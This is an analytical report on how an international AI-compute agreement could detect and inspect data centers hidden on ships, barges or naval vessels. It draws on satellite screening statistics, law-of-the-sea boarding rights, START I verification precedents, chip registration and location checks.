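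Port checks do not always expose ships with stolen identities. Tankers with stolen identities passed checks in Malaysia eight times, according to Malaysiakini's *'Zombie tankers' with stolen identities passed Malaysian port checks eight times* (2026). But those ships were actual tankers. Inspectors who went below deck would find it harder to overlook thousands of servers where the oil tanks should be.

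Satellite images can show that a ship is broadcasting a false position, but they can't identify its cargo. In October 2025 the CCH Gas, a 283-meter LNG tanker, broadcast one position off Malaysia while it lay beside a sanctioned tanker at another. gCaptain's *Sanctions, Seizures and the Limits of Maritime Visibility* reports that images revealed the deception, based on analysis by SynMax, a company that sells ship tracking. Analysts could infer the cargo because the other tanker had loaded at a Russian terminal that February, but a compute ship has no similar cargo history to trace.

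### A barge in the state's own port

Staying still is normal for a barge at a quay, and its power, data links and technicians can come from shore. The remaining clues are mostly those analysts use on land, such as construction, a new substation and equipment deliveries.

Analysts could photograph the berth repeatedly by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applied this method to a data center in the United Arab Emirates and to xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The images contradicted some of the companies' public claims about construction. Images of a port are harder to interpret because cranes, trucks and generators are common there.

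Barges are also easy to leave out of a search. The fleet statistics in UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, cover only seagoing ships with engines. A verifier who started from such a list would miss an engineless barge like the one at Stockton.

### A naval vessel

Navies refit ships in closed yards, encrypt their communications, refuel from their own supply ships and often leave vessels at the pier for months, all of which would help hide a compute ship. A large transport or supply ship would probably suit a cheater better than a warship, because it has more room and the navy could spare it more easily.

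The best remaining clue may be that the ship has stopped doing its usual job. Rivals track one another's larger naval ships individually, so they might notice that a supply ship no longer supplied anyone, though they would find it much harder to prove why.

The navy can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse visitors. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, advise states to keep AI hardware away from military equipment, because inspectors at a sensitive site may notice secrets unrelated to their task. They expect an inspector at an ordinary data center to learn very little beyond what the visit is meant to check. A state that put its chips on a naval ship would, perhaps deliberately, make them harder to inspect.

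### A thousand suspects for five ships

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether analysts can pick out a compute ship, real or simulated. Any detection rate is therefore a guess, but an example shows why even a very good screening program would flag many ships as suspects.

Suppose there are 100,000 merchant ships and five carry AI chips. The true total is a little higher, at about 116,000 in early 2026, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). The program flags 95% of the compute ships but also 1% of the others:

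Compute ships flagged = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

Other ships flagged = 99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one flagged ship in 210 would carry AI chips, because the program wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ships and there are 20,000 ordinary ships for every compute ship.

The simplest way to shorten the list is to ignore ships with a gross tonnage of 1,000 or less, which would have trouble holding 50 MW of computers and the engines and fuel to power them. About 53% of the ships in UNCTAD's count are above that size. If false alarms are equally common at all sizes, this filter reduces them from 1,000 to about 530.

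A minimum of 25,000 gross tons would leave about 160 ships, because only 16% of the ships in the Equasis report are that large. But it would probably exclude the 120-meter ship that MOL and Kinetics plan, whose gross tonnage is likely to be 10,000 or less. Analysts should also measure size from radar images, because a crew can broadcast a false length.

A second clue can do much more than the size filter. Its effect on the odds that a flagged ship carries AI chips is

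New odds = old odds × (share of compute ships with the clue ÷ share of wrongly flagged ships with the clue)

Suppose that 90% of compute ships have the second clue, as do 5% of the ships that the program flagged wrongly. Finding the clue on a flagged ship then multiplies the odds that it is a compute ship by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. With the lower size limit, about 27 ordinary ships and four compute ships remain, so roughly one suspect in seven is a compute ship.

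| Stage | Compute ships left | Others left, above 1,000 gross tonnage | Others left, at least 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen and size filter | 4.75 | 530 | 164 |
| Second clue, shared by 5% of false alarms | 4.3 | 27 | 8 |
| Second clue, shared by 50% | 4.3 | 265 | 82 |
| Second clue, shared by 90% | 4.3 | 477 | 147 |

The table assumes that all five compute ships pass the size filter. Screening by each clue can wrongly remove some of them. The chance that all five are still on the list is 77% after the first screen and 46% after the second clue. This matters to a verifier who wants to seize every chip, but one who only has to prove a violation needs to find just one ship.

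A major power could manage even 1,000 suspect ships. If aircraft and high-resolution satellites examined ten ships a day closely, they would finish in 100 days. If an independent second clue cut the list to 31 ships, they would finish in about three days. Analysts could also take a cleared ship off the list until it next spent time in a yard.

A trial program could measure the false-alarm rate now, because today's merchant fleet contains almost no compute ships and nearly every flagged ship would be a false alarm. The detection rate is harder to test without building a compute ship, though power ships could stand in for one in tests of heat and fuel use.

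### When clues come from the same fact

The factor of 18 applies only if the second clue is largely independent of the first among ordinary ships. Staying in one place, using too much fuel for the distance sailed and giving off heat without moving are not independent, because a ship that runs large machines while it stays still, such as a floating oil plant, would show all three. If half of the wrongly flagged ships also showed the second clue, the factor would fall to 1.8 and 265 ordinary ships would remain flagged.

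The closest real example is a search for Chinese fishing vessels that may work for the state. CSIS's *Signals in the Swarm* began with 11,895 radio identities recorded near Taiwan in 2024 and kept the 315 that belonged to Chinese-flagged fishing vessels. One of its two tests flagged 74 vessels that spent more than 30% of their time in unproductive areas, such as military drill zones, and less than 10% in good fishing grounds. The other flagged 121, based mainly on their hours in the drill zones.

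Together the tests flagged 128 vessels, so 67 must have been flagged by both. If the tests had been independent, only about 28 would have been. More than 90% of the vessels on the shorter list were also on the longer one, so requiring both tests to flag a vessel would have removed few from the shorter list. This overlap is unsurprising because both tests use the same ship tracks and the same map of fishing grounds.

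CSIS acknowledges that it cannot observe intent, so nobody knows how many of the 128 vessels were working for the state. One suspected vessel had 11 radio identities, so the list may also count some vessels more than once. The first filter relied on each vessel's recorded flag and type, so it would have removed a state vessel posing as a cargo ship.

Owners of shadow-fleet ships often combine name changes, AIS gaps and shell companies, according to *Russia's shadow fleet presents sustained hybrid war threat at sea* by ACLED, a group that collects data on conflicts. A ship with one of these signs of evasion is therefore likely to have the others. The IMO's database listed 587 ships under false flags in November, up from 529 in April, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). So a ship that hides its identity is much more likely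 to be carrying oil than AI chips.

A cheater could make a compute ship look more like other ships by sailing it at 5 knots instead of anchoring it. The warm water it discharges would disperse, and its fuel use would look less strange. But it would still burn far more fuel than such a slow voyage needs, and a merchant ship that never called at a port would look odd.

A better second clue would come from a different kind of source, such as a shipyard's engine order, a gap in chip sales records or a report from a technician. The operator of an innocent oil plant might have ordered large engines, but nothing should link the plant to missing AI chips.

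### How promising is the idea for a cheater?

A ship's mobility removes one of the main advantages of watching a fixed site, the ability to compare images over months or years. After the ship moves, analysts have to find it again and confirm that it is the same ship before they can add a new image to its history. A change of name or radio identity can break that history, and a port or navy yard can help hide the installation of the chips.

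Verifiers would have far fewer large ships to check than buildings on land. Equasis lists 20,762 ships with a gross tonnage of at least 25,000. That is about as many as the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, but on land verifiers also have to consider millions of other buildings. They could keep a file on every large ship from its launch. Yards in China, South Korea and Japan completed 91% of new tonnage in 2025, and a large hull usually spends months under construction where satellites can photograph it. India, Bangladesh and Turkey handled 80% of ship recycling, so verifiers could compare those countries' scrapping records with the IMO numbers still in use.

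These records would be less useful against China, whose yards delivered 54.6% of new tonnage in 2024. China could build a compute ship, register it and issue its papers without involving another country. Analysts could still use satellite images to count the hulls leaving Chinese yards, but an extra hull would not stand out unless they matched each launch to a ship in service.

Baker and colleagues expect disguised or underground data centers to need more accomplices than ordinary ones, and a compute ship would add shipyard workers and sailors to the people who must keep the secret. Large AI projects already involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. These lists probably leave out people who build and maintain the data centers. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people needed,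 making leaks less likely.

The evidence suggests that a verifier has the advantage over a ship running tens of megawatts of computing on the open sea. The ship would be one of a limited number of large hulls, it would behave strangely, and a single confirmed sighting could lead to continuous tracking. A cheating state would do better with a barge or naval vessel in its own port, though secrecy and restricted access would protect that vessel more than its mobility would.

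A working merchant ship with a single computing container would be even harder to identify. The container's computers would need only about 2% as much fuel as a large container ship burns at high speed. The ship could keep to its normal route and deliver real cargo while the container carried out a training run that the MIRI draft would ban. The ship's movement, heat and hull size would not help identify it, so verifiers would have to rely on informants and on tracking the chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

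## Inspection rights at sea and treaty rules for mobile compute

The right to board a suspicious ship depends on where the ship is, whose flag it flies and whether a government operates it. Under existing law, a rival navy could seldom inspect a compute ship without the flag state's consent. States can give that consent in advance by treaty. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive treaty rules for mobile missiles. The MIRI draft treaty draws on those rules but contains no rules for ships.

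### Who may board

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, or *UNCLOS*, divides the sea into zones. China is a party to it, and the United States, which is not, treats its navigation rules as binding customary law.

| Where the ship is | Who may board a merchant ship | Who may board a naval ship |
|---|---|---|
| Its own state's ports and territorial waters, up to 22 km from the coast | That state | That state |
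| Another state's territorial waters | Its flag state or the coastal state, with limits if it is only passing through | Its flag state, though the coastal state can order it to leave |
| Another state's exclusive economic zone, up to 370 km from the coast | Its flag state, or the coastal state in matters such as fishing | Its flag state |
| The high seas | Its flag state, with narrow exceptions | Its flag state |

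A barge in its own state's port has the strongest legal protection. Foreign ships may pass through territorial waters but must keep moving and may not survey the area.

In its exclusive economic zone, a coastal state controls fishing, energy production and the construction of installations for economic purposes. Such installations would include a commercial data center on the seabed or on piles. A ship sailing through the zone remains under its flag state's law. A moored compute ship could count as either a ship or an installation, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines neither term. Foreign navies may sail through the zone, but China objects to foreign military surveys in its zone, so a search there with sonar or listening buoys could cause a confrontation.

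On the high seas, every state has the right to sail ships under its flag, and only the flag state may enforce its law aboard them. CCDCOE's *Law of the sea*, a guide from a NATO-accredited research center, describes this as a way to prevent interference with shipping. The main exception is the right of visit in Article 110 of the convention. A warship may stop a foreign merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect one of five things:

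- piracy
- slave trading
- unauthorized radio or television broadcasting to the public
- having no nationality
- having the same nationality as the warship while hiding it

Carrying undeclared AI chips is not on the list of grounds for boarding, and a private satellite link is not a public broadcast. Even when a ground applies, the boarding party must first check the ship's papers and may search further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation.

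The fourth ground is the most useful against a compute ship, because a ship with a false flag may have no nationality. The British Navy seized the tanker Smyrtos in June on suspicion of this. A compute ship with forged papers would therefore be easier to board lawfully than one openly registered in the state that owns the chips. Another state that suspected the openly registered ship could report it to the flag state, which would have to investigate, but a flag state that was cheating would be investigating itself.

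Warships have complete immunity on the high seas, as do other government ships on non-commercial service. A state could claim that immunity for a compute ship by putting it into government service.

### Consent in advance

In December 2002, Spanish marines boarded the So San in the Arabian Sea at the request of the United States. They had grounds to board because the ship flew no flag. Under sacks of cement, they found 15 Scud missiles. Yemen said it had bought them, and the United States let the ship go because the right to search it did not provide a legal basis for seizing the cargo.

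The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative the next year. More than 100 states have since endorsed its principles for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction, though China has not. The initiative creates no new boarding rights. It encourages states to use the powers they have and to respond quickly when another state asks for consent to board a ship.

The United States has gone further by signing boarding agreements with 11 states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have the world's largest ship registries. Under the agreement with Liberia, the United States may assume consent to board if Liberia does not answer within two hours. These agreements cover weapons of mass destruction and related materials, so they would have to be amended to cover AI chips. They would help with a compute ship under a commercial flag such as Liberia's, but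 not under the Chinese or Russian flag.

The UN Security Council can authorize boardings without a flag state's agreement. Its resolution to enforce an arms embargo on Libya required navies only to make good-faith efforts to obtain consent. In November 2020, German soldiers on an EU mission boarded the Turkish container ship Roseline A after Turkey did not reply in time to a request for consent. Turkey then objected, and the soldiers left before completing the search. The EU had stronger legal authority than in most boardings but did not want to use it against an ally. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution, so the Council would be of little use against any of them.

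An AI agreement could itself solve much of the legal problem, because Article 110 makes an exception for powers that states grant by treaty. Each party could agree in advance to let the others board ships under its flag, and could waive immunity for its government ships. The agreement would not bind a flag state that refused to join.

### HavenCo and the idea of escaping every government

Some people have openly tried to put computers at sea, believing that no government could regulate them there. The best-known attempt was HavenCo, which in 2000 began renting out servers on a wartime gun platform about 12 kilometers off the English coast. The family occupying the platform called it the Principality of Sealand and claimed it was independent.

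No state recognized the claim. Britain had extended its territorial waters from three to 12 nautical miles in 1987, which put the platform inside them. HavenCo depended on other countries for its network links, fuel and banking. It attracted few customers, fell out with the Sealand family and went offline in 2008. It failed mainly for commercial reasons, so its case does not show how Britain would have responded to a serious threat.

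In 2023 Del Complex, an art project by Sterling Crispin that calls itself an "alternate reality corporation", announced a fictional set of barges called the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster. Each barge would sit in international waters, hold 10,000 H100s and count as a sovereign state. Some news sites reported it as a real plan. The legal theory would not have worked even for real barges, because anchoring a barge on the high seas does not create a state.

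A ship that flew no flag would lose its main protection, since any navy may visit a ship without nationality. Its owner would also struggle to buy chips, because the MIRI draft has a presumption against selling them to anyone outside the participating states. The flag of a state outside the agreement would protect a compute ship much better than a claim of independence.

### How START I handled mobile missiles

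The closest precedent for rules on mobile compute is START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. Both sides could count missile silos by satellite, but a launcher on a truck or train could move between photographs. The US State Department's *START Treaty* gives the rules in full. The last column of the table is a judgment about how well each rule would work for AI chips.

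| Rule in START I | What it achieved for missiles | Value for mobile AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Each group of up to 10 road-mobile launchers had a base area of at most 5 square km | Gave satellites small areas to watch | High for barges at listed berths |
| Owners gave notice of relocations and completed them within 25 days | Made an unannounced move suspicious | High for ships that have to change berth |
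| Owners displayed launchers in the open within 12 hours of a request | Let satellites count launchers normally kept under roofs | Low, because the chips are inside the hull |
| Every mobile missile had a unique number | Made an unlisted missile clear evidence of cheating | High once inspectors are aboard |
| Foreign monitors watched the gates of assembly plants | Counted new missiles at the source | High for chips, but only with monitors inside the plant |
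| No long-range ballistic missiles on surface ships, and no launchers on the seabed | Kept missiles out of places that are hard to inspect | High as a legal rule, but it does not help find a ship |

The small base areas simplified the search most. A launcher could travel within a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, but the owner had to base it in one of the small areas, where the shelters could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared. Each side could make seven display requests a year, and each request could cover up to a tenth of the other side's road-mobile launchers. By choosing different launchers each time, a side could check up to 70% of them in a year. For each display, the owner had to open the shelter roofs and put the launchers beside the shelters or halfway out.

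The numbers were simple tags. According to the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, the owner used its own technology to apply a production number to each missile, and inspectors had the right to read it. For newly built missiles in canisters, the owner put one number on the canister and another on the missile's first stage, and reported the pairing. Before a new missile left the factory, the owner also told the monitors at the gate its number. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists the monitored plants as Votkinsk and Pavlograd on the Soviet side and Thiokol on the American side.

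These measures supported one another. Satellite images could show how many launchers were at a base, inspectors could use a missile's number to check whether it was on the list, and gate monitors could show whether any new missiles were missing from the list. Each side could also inspect suspect sites for secret assembly. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, judged that the measures gave high confidence in compliance over the 15 years in which START I was in force. This record is good evidence that rivals can accept and carry out such rules, but weaker evidence that the rules would have exposed a small hidden force, since a missile that nobody found would not appear in it.

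New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, dropped START I's monitoring at Votkinsk and its inspections after large exercises but kept the unique numbers, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. By then Russia had only 35 facilities to inspect, compared with about 70 under START I.

Two differences limit the comparison with AI. First, a limit on AI training may leave much less room for cheating. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying START*, written before the treaty was final, acknowledged that mobile missiles were harder to count than silos, but argued that this was tolerable because both sides would keep so many weapons that only large-scale cheating would be militarily significant. By contrast, a single container of AI chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within days. Rules modeled on START would be better suited to detecting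 a fleet that could train a frontier model than to detecting one container.

Mobile missiles and mobile data centers also differ in why they move. Mobile missiles are meant to survive a surprise attack, so their owners need to be able to hide them. START I therefore let either side disperse its forces in a crisis, as often and for as long as it wished, and suspend notices, displays and inspections in the meantime. An ordinary data center does not need to be hidden, and an AI agreement could require parties to report its location at all times. But the MIRI draft allows parties to attack or disable chips as a last resort, which would give a state that feared this a reason to want its own chips to be mobile.

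### Registering chips and the ships that carry them

The MIRI draft requires parties to register chips as well as buildings, which is the right starting point for mobile compute. The register includes serial numbers where they are available, and each party must update it every 90 days. The duty to register applies within a party's jurisdiction, which would normally include ships under its flag.

The other provisions fit ships badly. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. A barge in a major port could meet that standard, but a ship in mid-ocean could not. The draft also requires parties to get approval for any transfer of chips, but does not make clear whether a voyage counts as a transfer if the chips stay on the same ship. If a voyage does not count, a state could register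 a ship in one port and use it anywhere.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* has a similar gap. It proposes that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to confirm that the chips do not leave. If the data center were on a ship, the cameras could show every server still in its rack even after the ship had moved. The 2025 verification reports by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues likewise set out no procedure for boarding a ship.

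An agreement could borrow from START I by requiring owners to declare every floating data center when construction begins, list its berths and give notice before moving it. A register could link each chip's serial number to the hull's IMO number, much as START I linked a missile to its canister. Inspectors could then check a random sample of servers instead of reading every serial number. If 1% of the servers aboard were unregistered, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

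### Location checks by signal delay

A chip could also help to prove where it is. Several servers at known places would each send it a message, and the chip would sign a reply with a secret key. The time until the reply arrives sets a limit on the distance:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometers a second, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the key is within 150 kilometers of the server. A cheater can delay a reply to seem farther away, but cannot seem closer. With several servers, the chip must be where the circles around them all overlap.

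| Connection | Typical round trip | Maximum distance from the server |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber to a server in the same port | under 1 ms | under 150 km |
| Low-orbit satellite | about 30 ms | 4,500 km |
| High-orbit (geostationary) satellite | at least 480 ms | 72,000 km, so no information |

These distances are calculated from the speed of light, not measured in tests. The method is precise enough to confirm the region of a barge with a fiber connection, but not its berth. For a ship on a satellite link, it could confirm little more than which ocean the ship is in. A verifier who knew the satellite's position could subtract part of the path, but an unexplained delay of 10 milliseconds would still add 1,500 kilometers of uncertainty.

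The ship's movement hardly affects a single measurement, but it matters between checks because a ship sailing at 10 knots covers about 440 kilometers a day. A satellite tracker sealed to the hull would be more precise, though the owner might feed it false signals. The verifier could compare the position it reports with satellite images and investigate any mismatch.

Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main weakness. If a state extracted it, a small device on shore could respond to the checks in place of chips at sea. The checks also need either new chips or a second processor added to existing ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a version secure enough to use against a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since. They hope engineers could then fit it to existing chips within one to two years.

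Location checks are therefore best for discovering that declared chips have gone missing. If a chip stopped responding, the verifier would get an alert but would not know where the chip was. The checks would not detect chips that were never registered.

### Watching factories and shipyards

START I's gate monitoring worked partly because a long-range missile is too big to smuggle out in a car. Under an earlier missile treaty, monitors could weigh or x-ray only vehicles large enough to carry one. An AI chip fits in a bag, so a guard at the gate would miss it. Under the MIRI draft, monitors would instead follow production from memory and processor manufacturing through testing and packaging to assembly. This is more intrusive, but only two or three companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

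Shipyards are a weaker place to monitor, because there are many more of them and nearly everything they build is legitimate. Continuous monitoring of every yard would be expensive, and navies would resist it in theirs. A narrower rule could require yards to report any ship with tens of megawatts of generating capacity beyond what its propulsion and declared trade require. Inspectors could visit the ship before it left the yard, so they would not have to find it or board it at sea. This rule would catch purpose-built compute ships but not a merchant ship that took on one data center container later.

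### Challenge inspections afloat

The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but leaves out the words that would cover ships. The convention allows inspections in a state's territory and "any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that state, as Scher and colleagues quote it. In their draft, access comes from "the nation in which the site is present". Restoring the convention's wording would extend the duty to ships on the high seas with little difficulty. States might still not request inspections, since none requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

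The draft's 24-hour deadline for granting access would also need adapting. A ship could sail 440 kilometers in that time, so the side requesting the inspection would need the right to follow it as soon as it makes the request. The draft already lets officials watch a site during the wait and inspect people and vehicles that leave. At sea, the right to inspect would have to cover boats, helicopters and anything that goes overboard.

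The crew might try to throw the chips overboard. A 50 MW hull full of H100s would hold about 5,250 servers, so the crew would have to drop one every 16 seconds to dump them all within 24 hours. A single 1 MW container would hold about 106 servers, which a crew could dump in a few hours. The racks, pipes and power equipment would remain, but they would not prove how many chips had been there. For small clusters, the agreement would need a much shorter deadline, or a rule that treated dumping equipment during the wait as a violation.

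Naval ships are the hardest case politically, but START I offers a precedent. It let each side check how many warheads the missiles deployed on the other's submarines carried, even though those submarines were among the most secret vessels in either navy. Inspectors looking for AI servers would have to enter more of the ship than inspectors checking one missile, though the owner could cover unrelated equipment. By contrast, the MIRI draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites and relies more on automated monitoring, which an undeclared cluster would not have.

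If a flag state refused an inspection, the draft would let other parties seize or destroy the chips as a last resort. States that joined the agreement would have accepted that possibility. For ships of states outside it, Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. That argument is contestable because the Charter refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not one. The flag state could also see boarding the ship as an attack.

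The simplest rule would copy START I's ban and forbid clusters above the registration threshold at sea except at declared berths. The barges that Keppel and Samsung plan could continue under monitoring. Panthalassa's Ocean-3, with power for about 35 H100e, would need an exemption. Inspectors would still need the right to board ships, but if they found a larger cluster on a ship in the open sea, they could prove a violation without checking the register.
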